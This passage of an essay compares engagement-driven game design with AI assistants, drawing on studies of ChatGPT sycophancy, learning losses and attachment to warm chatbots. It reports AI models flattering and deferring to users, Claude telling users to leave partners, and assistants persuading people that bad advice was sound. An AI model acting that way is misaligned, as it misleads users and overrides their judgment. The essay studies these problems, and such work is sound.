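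OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases, give more weight to hands-on testing and let interested users try some versions early. It also said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests looked good. This last change matters most because it lets testers overrule favourable A/B results.

The company also promised to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction, which would help only with flattery that people tire of. It promised more personalization too, such as a choice of personalities. Users could then ask for blunt answers, though the later experiments with profiles suggest that some kinds of personalization can make the problem worse.

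The version that replaced HH was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic and annoying. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that these included the March version, which OpenAI had just restored. The company kept that version to preserve its gains in maths, science and coding.

### Usage figures in later decisions

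OpenAI began tracking how often people used ChatGPT in early 2023. Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this was controversial because some colleagues didn't see why usage mattered. By April 2025, the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure.

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model. It was less validating than GPT-4o and pushed back more against delusional thinking. Some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, according to employees who saw the message. The message linked to a list of goals, including a 5% increase in daily users by the end of the year.

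*Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that Altman declared a "code red" in December over competition from Google and put ChatGPT's popularity ahead of more ambitious research. According to the same Wall Street Journal article, GPT-4o owed much to users' choices. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed people two answers and recorded which they preferred. Versions trained heavily on these choices did very well with users but improved little on OpenAI's tests of science and reasoning. Engineers kept relying on the choices in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

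That gap shows that training can make a model's answers more popular with users without much improving what the model can do. The extra popularity may still be worth something, since an answer can become clearer or kinder without any improvement in scientific reasoning.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company builds ChatGPT to help users "thrive and reach their goals". She said it also looks at whether they return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". Game companies make the same inference when they treat retention as evidence of enjoyment. But the HH version of ChatGPT also brought more people back, and OpenAI withdrew it within days.

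A goal of 5% more daily users also doesn't specify how a team should reach it. Fixing errors, answering faster and flattering people might all work, and the user count wouldn't show which one did. The goals therefore don't show that OpenAI chose flattery. OpenAI had hoped ChatGPT would reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, but it did not, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

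Some of OpenAI's decisions went against usage signals. It made GPT-5 less validating even though many people had liked the older style. In early 2026, it announced that it would retire GPT-4o on February 13, and users protested. Fortune (2026) reports that 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose the model every day, and estimates that this was about 100,000 people. OpenAI was willing to upset these users, but they were such a small share of the total that the decision doesn't show what OpenAI would do if a safer model might drive away many more.

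### Is a warm answer a sycophantic one?

All this evidence depends on telling sycophancy apart from ordinary politeness. This is fairly easy with factual questions, because the researcher knows the right answer. It is harder with personal advice, where researchers often look for "social sycophancy", meaning signs such as validation, indirect language and a positive tone.

*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) objects that these are also signs of receptiveness, which means showing people that you have considered their view even if you disagree. If a user loves a poem, an assistant can say that it understands why and still point out the poem's flaws. Tests of social sycophancy may penalize that answer for its tone, even though its judgment is independent.

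The researchers used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Among replies that said the person was in the wrong, those with higher scores for social sycophancy also scored higher for receptiveness (correlation 0.64). AI models produced both scores, so part of the correlation could come from shared quirks in how those models judge language.

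An experiment by Isley and colleagues gives better evidence. They asked an AI model to rewrite human replies to be more receptive without changing the verdict on who was at fault. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, yet the rewritten replies scored much higher for social sycophancy, so greater agreement about fault can't explain the increase.

The researchers then showed 200 people pairs of original and rewritten replies. People rated the rewritten versions of human replies 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale and thought the person asking would be more likely to listen to that advice. Participants who thought that person was in the wrong also preferred the rewrites. Rewriting AI models' replies raised ratings by only 0.13 points. The models' replies were already more receptive than those of the forum's human commenters, some of whom were harsh, so there was less to improve.

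These ratings show that people like receptive criticism and expect it to work, but as satisfaction signals they can't show whether anyone would take the criticism better.

Isley and colleagues measured deference separately by giving a model the same conflict twice, once as told by the user and once in the third person. A score of 0.5 means the user's perspective made no difference on average to how much blame the model assigned, and a higher score means the model sided with the user. Three leading models scored between 0.47 and 0.50. When the researchers told two of them to be more receptive, their scores rose to 0.54 and 0.56. Warmth and deference are therefore different, but asking a model for warmth can also make it somewhat more deferential.

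Having the model reach its judgment first and then rewrite the answer in a more receptive tone largely avoided this. Both models became much more receptive, while their deference scores ended at 0.48 and 0.50. The test covers only moral advice and one kind of deference, so a model that passed could still give in to a user who insists on a wrong date.

Researchers who test for sycophancy also rarely measure how people perceive the answers. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, found no study in their review that did. They suggest calling the behaviour "agreeableness bias" unless researchers have measured this perception.

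*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) studied users' own accounts in 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Some users tested the assistant by proposing bad ideas or pretending to be someone else. Others, especially people dealing with trauma or isolation, sought affirming answers. The researchers searched for words related to sycophancy, so their sample can't show how common either group is, but it does show that the same agreeable answer can annoy one user and comfort another.

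A thumbs-up doesn't show whether the user liked an answer's tone or its verdict. A company could test this by showing users some pairs of answers that differ only in tone and others that differ only in verdict. It could then use people's preferences to train the assistant's tone, and other evidence to train its judgment.

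## Where the games record applies to assistants

Games tuned for play time or return visits sometimes benefited players less than those measures indicated. For example, people made more attempts when a number game was easier but improved more slowly, and Candy Crush players felt a strong urge to continue even after frustrating levels. Researchers have since found some similar gaps between use and benefit among people who use AI assistants. Assistants also differ from games in ways that make some of these problems easier to avoid and others harder.

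### Ease and learning

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave American adults 12 fraction problems. Some people worked alone, while others had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given the model every solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the result. They then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone.

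Users solved more problems and skipped fewer while they had the assistant. Afterwards, they solved 57% of the final problems, while people who had worked alone throughout solved 74%. They also skipped 20% of those problems, compared with 11% for people who had worked alone, although wrong answers carried no penalty.

Part of this gap probably came from the way the researchers screened participants. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with the AI could pass by copying its answers. Exclusions removed 26% of the people who worked alone and only 3% of those with the AI. In a second experiment, they screened people before the AI appeared. Among the 585 who remained, those given the AI solved 71% of the final problems and the others solved 77%, a gap about a third as large as in the first experiment. The difference in skipping was no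 longer statistically significant.

The second experiment also asked people how they had used the assistant:

| How people worked | Share of the AI group | Final problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly asked the AI for answers | 61% | 65% |
| Asked for hints or clarification | 27% | 76% |
| Had the AI but reported not using it | 12% | 89% |
| Never had the AI | – | 77% |

These figures can't show that asking for answers caused the low scores, because people chose how to use the assistant. The groups had done about equally well at the start, but on three easy problems, which are a crude test of skill. People who ignored the help may still have been better at fractions or keener to practise.

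Other trials have found similar losses. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students. Students who had GPT-4 while practising maths did 48% better during practice, then 17% worse on an exam without it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes a trial by Shen and Tamkin in which 52 software developers learned something new, some with AI and some without. Those with AI scored 17% lower on a later test without it. They also did not finish the learning task significantly faster, although a trial this small could miss a moderate gain in speed.

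But AI help can also improve learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations among 211 people, and most of the gain lasted a week. People who asked the assistant to explain concepts gained most, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had access. The contrast between explanations and ready answers fits Liu and colleagues' table, but it has the same weakness because people again chose how to use the help.

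The evidence about lasting effects is thinner. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a 30-month study of 26,811 Chinese secondary students, in which researchers estimated that adopting AI raised homework scores and lowered closed-book exam scores. They did not assign AI at random. The paper also cautions that short experiments don't establish a lasting loss of skill.

A company that looked only at finished homework or solved problems would see the assistant succeeding in most of these studies. The maths game had the same problem. But users only sometimes want to learn. Someone splitting a restaurant bill may not want to practise fractions. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. They don't count such a loss as disempowering unless people need the skill to understand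 the world or act on their values.

### Confidence and skill

Hidden difficulty adjustment made players overconfident in experiments where they bet on their own success. AI help is usually visible, so users could take it into account when they judge their own ability, though this may still be hard.

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) had people solve logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could request AI help. The researchers varied the cost of a request, and people asked more often when it was lower. Those who had asked for help did worse once it was gone, and predictions based on their assisted results overestimated how well they would do alone.

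A teacher who relied on the assisted results would make the same mistake, and so might the learner. But the finding is about a prediction calculated from scores, not what people believe about themselves. Researchers could measure those beliefs as the game experiments did, by having people bet on their next unaided puzzle just after the help ends. If only the people who had used AI bet too optimistically, the assistant would be the likely cause.

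### Liking and wanting

The studies of near misses and hard levels in Candy Crush reported players' urge to continue but not their enjoyment. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) measured both in users of AI. The researchers identified a pattern in the internal activity of the language model Llama-3.1-70B that made it seek a relationship with the user, through humour, displays of emotion and talk about itself. Adding this pattern made the model warmer, and subtracting it made the model colder and more formal.

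The researchers built five versions and randomly assigned one to each of 2,028 British adults, who talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the lead was 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones.

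Attachment, however, increased. Over the month, people who used warm versions reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and this difference grew. They also expressed about 6 points more interest in future AI companionship. Kirk and colleagues conclude that wanting grew while liking declined.

Sadness at parting is an imperfect measure of wanting, though. Most of the increase came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access to the model. The experiment also set the conversation schedule, so it can't show whether anyone would have talked longer than they intended.

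The researchers also tracked each person's ratings and found that 23.0% came to want the AI more while liking it less, which they call a signal of dependency. That percentage includes people with cold versions. Kirk and colleagues estimate one extra case for every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cold one. Together with the odds ratio they report, this implies a rate of about 25% with warm versions and 21% with cold ones, so most of the people who showed this pattern would probably have shown it with a cold version too. Among people who discussed personal matters with a warm version, the estimate rose to one extra case in every 11.

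A month with a warm version did not measurably change people's emotional or social health compared with a cold one. The 95% interval for emotional health ran from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so any average effect was likely small. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. As in the studies of playing time, an average close to zero could still hide harm to a few people.

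People liked a moderately warm version best, and that version also produced the most attachment. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was somewhat cooler. A company that tuned its assistant to first impressions would therefore tend to make it warmer, stopping near the level that produces the most attachment.

### Averages and minorities

Sharma and colleagues studied ordinary use of Anthropic's assistant Claude. They had AI models classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for those that could leave users with false beliefs or in which users handed moral judgments or personal decisions over to Claude. They call this disempowerment "potential" because a transcript rarely shows what happened to the user afterwards.

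A severe risk of false beliefs, the most common of the three severe risks, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 a day. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software development, which accounted for about 40% of use.

These are shares of conversations rather than people, because the researchers examined each conversation separately. If severe cases were spread evenly, someone who had 1,000 conversations a year would have a 53% chance of at least one in that year. If they were concentrated among a few heavy users, far fewer people would be affected, but each of them much more often. The distinction matters because a small minority can have a very different experience from everyone else, as the high spenders in the Japanese puzzle game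 did. In Kirk and colleagues' survey, heavy users were 11 times as likely as others to have turned to AI for companionship or emotional support, which is one reason to look at them.

To see whether ratings reveal these risks, Sharma and colleagues also classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. The share of thumbs-up ratings was higher than average in conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, and in those where users appeared to have adopted a false belief. It was well below average when users had apparently acted against their own values on Claude's advice. Signs of this often included regret, such as users saying they should have trusted their own intuition.

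The ratings thus reflected only the harm that users recognized. This doesn't prove that users would have disliked a more careful answer, since nobody showed them one. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't.

Training on human preferences does not necessarily make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and selected among them with the kind of reward model used to train Claude. Stronger selection did not much change the share of disempowering answers. Anthropic had trained the reward model to favour honest and harmless answers as well as helpful ones, which may explain why it did not favour disempowering answers even though raters seemed to prefer them. But it often failed to select a better answer when one was available.

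### Where the comparison fails

Many assistant tasks have results that someone can check, such as whether a program passes its tests or a sum is right. A match-three studio has no such test of whether a level was fun. People also seem able to separate a useful assistant from an appealing one. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, participants found the warm versions more engaging but rated them no more helpful, and this stayed true all month. Asking users whether an answer helped may therefore give a company better information than asking which answer they prefer. However, checking results doesn't solve the learning problem, which arose in Liu and colleagues' experiments even though the AI gave correct answers.

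Heavy use also costs the provider of an assistant money, because every answer uses computing power. An extra round of a match-three game costs the studio almost nothing. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and each answer costs the provider one cent. The provider keeps $15 if the subscriber asks for 500 answers and loses $10 if they ask for 3,000. The provider therefore has a good reason to want the assistant to solve a problem in one reply instead of five.

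That reason has limits. A subscriber must still want to renew, and a flattering assistant may encourage renewal without long conversations. Some customers pay by usage, so longer tasks bring in more revenue. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that usage-based pricing and retention targets reward continued interaction even when less would be better for the user. OpenAI set a goal for daily users while selling subscriptions, so the cost of producing answers evidently doesn't remove a company's interest in frequent use.

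A satisfaction rating is also closer to approval than play time is. Someone may play 40 rounds out of habit, but a thumbs-up is at least a judgment about the answer. That should make ratings a better proxy, but an assistant can influence the judgment. It can persuade a user that its bad advice was sound, and the user may then rate it highly. A match-three game can't persuade a player that a wasted evening was well spent, so assistants are harder to evaluate in this respect.

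Advertising would make assistants more like free-to-play games. If the ads in a conversation earn more than the answers cost, every extra message is profitable, as every extra round is for a studio that shows video ads. The provider would then gain from an assistant that ends each answer with a tempting question, whether or not the user needs to continue.

Companion products differ in another way, because people come to them for the conversation itself. A long chat may mean the product is working, as a long session can in a game, but it may also mean that users are still attached to the chatbot after they have stopped enjoying it. Chai's chatbot, which the company tuned partly for longer conversations, is therefore closer to a casual game than a coding assistant is. The boundary between companions and other assistants is not sharp, since a third of the people in Kirk and colleagues' survey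 had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, mostly with general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT.

### Asking users later

If first impressions mislead, a company could ask for ratings again after several days or weeks. Kirk and colleagues did this in their trial, and the later ratings were less favourable to the warm versions. Anderson and colleagues propose follow-up questions for users who opt in, first to evaluate assistants and then, if the answers prove reliable, to train them.

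The delay might have to be long, since people still found the warm versions more engaging after four weeks. If the gap had kept shrinking at the same rate, it would have taken about 11 more sessions to disappear. Delayed ratings also work only if users come to see what went wrong. They should reveal a problem with an email that someone regrets sending, but probably not with a conspiracy theory that the person still believes.

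Late ratings are also hard to connect to particular answers. Someone who had 60 conversations in a month can't easily say which of them helped. A company can avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to two versions of the assistant and comparing their ratings a month later, without knowing which answers made the difference. It would also need to survey people who had stopped using the assistant.

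### Separate measures and control groups

A company can also keep some measures out of training so that they remain an independent check on the result. Sharma and colleagues' classifications can serve this purpose, and they revealed a risk that did not show up in thumbs-up ratings. OpenAI's promise to test for sycophancy before releases is similar. For an assistant meant to teach, the most obvious measure would be a test that students take without the assistant.

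An independent measure becomes less independent each time a company uses it to choose between versions of its assistant. Anderson and colleagues recommend repeating the same evaluations after major updates, which makes versions comparable but gives teams time to learn what passes. A company could keep a second set of questions, use it only occasionally, and hide it from the people who train the model.

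Long-running control groups are harder to copy from games. A studio can leave some players on last year's version, but an assistant from a year ago may be so much weaker that comparing it with the current one would mostly measure progress in AI. A better control group would get a current assistant without one element, such as memory or a training reward based on thumbs-up ratings. Developers can easily turn off memory, but they would have to train a second model to leave out the reward.

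Kirk and colleagues' trial tried this remedy on a small scale, keeping people on the same randomly assigned version for a month. It also tested memory by giving only some people's models access to their earlier conversations. Memory made people see the AI as slightly more of a friend but had little effect on most other outcomes.

### Results for heavy and vulnerable users

Sharma and colleagues partly tried this remedy by reporting results for conversations in which users seemed vulnerable. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, and disempowerment potential became more common as vulnerability increased. The study doesn't report such results for individuals or for heavy users.

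Ordinary A/B tests can easily miss such groups. Of 100,000 conversations with each version, only about 333 would involve a severely vulnerable user. If roughly half of those conversations received a thumbs-up, the two versions' thumbs-up rates would have to differ by nearly eight percentage points to reach statistical significance. A large provider could use millions of conversations instead, so the main obstacle is privacy, because the company must classify people's most sensitive conversations to identify these users. Sharma and colleagues reduced the risk by having software summarize groups of conversations, without showing researchers the originals.

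### Letting users choose the help

Players of one educational game were more willing to take on harder levels when they chose the difficulty themselves. An assistant could similarly let people choose between hints, explanations and finished answers. Anderson and colleagues suggest three roles: a "concierge" that carries out the request, a "collaborator" that thinks it through with the user, and a "coach" that challenges the user. The product would explain in plain language what each role changes.

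Researchers have tested parts of this idea. Liu and colleagues note that in Bastani and colleagues' trial, a tutor that guided students harmed their exam results less than unrestricted GPT-4 did. Wu and colleagues reduced the use of AI by making it harder to ask for. Many commercial assistants let users choose a personality, but that mostly changes the tone, not the amount of help.

Letting users choose between hints and answers may not achieve much by itself. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, 61% of participants with access to the AI mainly asked it for answers, although they could have asked for hints. They were earning a fixed payment for a short task, so they had little reason to learn fractions. A student with an exam next week might choose differently. A company could check this by randomly assigning students to a study mode that starts with either hints or answers, letting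 them all switch, and then testing them without help.

### Well-being or intent as the aim

These remedies would show a company more of what its assistant does, but the company would still have to decide what the assistant is for. Anderson and colleagues say it should serve users' long-term well-being when they ask for support or advice about their lives. For these requests, they want providers to offer at least one mode that people can choose, and to train and evaluate it on later outcomes such as less regret or steady progress towards a goal. They would keep the current approach for tasks such as coding and summaries.

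One example is someone who repeatedly asks an assistant for reassurance about a romantic interest's ambiguous signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a reasonable answer each time, but repeating it for weeks can keep the person from looking honestly at the situation. A system that scores one answer at a time won't detect this problem.

The paper describes three ways to train for the longer term. The one that takes the fewest resources is to score each answer for behaviour that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty. A company could also train a model to predict from part of a conversation how it will turn out. The method that takes the most resources is to compare entire conversations after learning whether people regretted them. Each method still requires someone to decide which outcomes are good.

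OpenAI describes a different aim in its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on October 29, 2026, organizes the document around faithfulness to human intent, which is the foundation, and four other values: minimizing harm, honesty, human agency and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

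*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage saying that a model fails people where they most need its abilities if it "optimizes for immediate approval", and replaces their judgment with its own if it "privately decides" what they really want. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they might regret it, but it should not treat that prediction as a decision the user has already made.

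The two aims lead to similar behaviour in this case, since Anderson and colleagues would also let the user override the assistant. But the aims differ in what counts as a good result. If the user hears the warning, sends the email anyway and regrets it a week later, the assistant has still done its job by the Model Spec's standard. The same conversation would score badly on a measure of later regret, and training on that measure would favour more persuasive warnings.

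OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) let context or a user's history override as many instructions as possible, partly to avoid paternalism. The 2026 version makes objectivity a stronger default. Users can ask for a particular point of view, but the model shouldn't adopt one just because they seem to want to hear it. A new section also tells the model to use memories and past conversations to understand people's preferences. Following both instructions may be difficult, because in earlier experiments a short profile of the user was enough to make models agree with the user more.

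Mowshowitz objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance for hard cases. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully follow the document. A written aim also does not determine what a company measures when it chooses between versions, so a team could endorse all five values and still release the version that brings back the most users.

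### Paternalism and poor measurement

Critics can object that targeting well-being lets a company decide how people should live. Anderson and colleagues reply that people would choose the mode, see brief reasons when the assistant disagreed, and could overrule it or turn it off. They concede that defaults and labels could still steer people. An optional mode may also miss those who most need it, because someone who goes to an assistant for constant reassurance has little reason to choose a coach.

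Sharma and colleagues strengthen the objection by arguing that an AI that substitutes its own values for the user's can disempower the user, even with good intentions. In some of the conversations they flagged, Claude told users that they must leave a partner it called toxic. A coach trained to improve relationships might give the same advice with more confidence. To meet their standard, the coach would have to help users work out what they value before challenging them.

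The other objection is that nobody can measure long-term well-being well enough to train on it. Follow-up answers are sparse and sensitive, and much else happens in a person's life between a conversation and a survey. Anderson and colleagues accept this but point out that companies already optimize for engagement and retention, and that this can affect people's lives without anyone checking how.

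That is a good argument for measuring well-being but, given Goodhart's law, a weaker one for training on it. An assistant trained to reduce reported regret, for example, could lower it by giving better advice or by reassuring people that their bad decisions were right.

General well-being scales may also be too insensitive to help choose between versions. Kirk and colleagues found no clear difference between warm and cold models in a four-week study of about 2,000 people. Narrowing their margin of error from 0.05 to 0.01 standard deviations would take about 25 times as many people, or roughly 50,000. A large provider could recruit that many volunteers but would still wait a month for each result. More specific questions, such as whether someone regrets a decision or can now do a task alone, would probably give clearer answers with fewer people.
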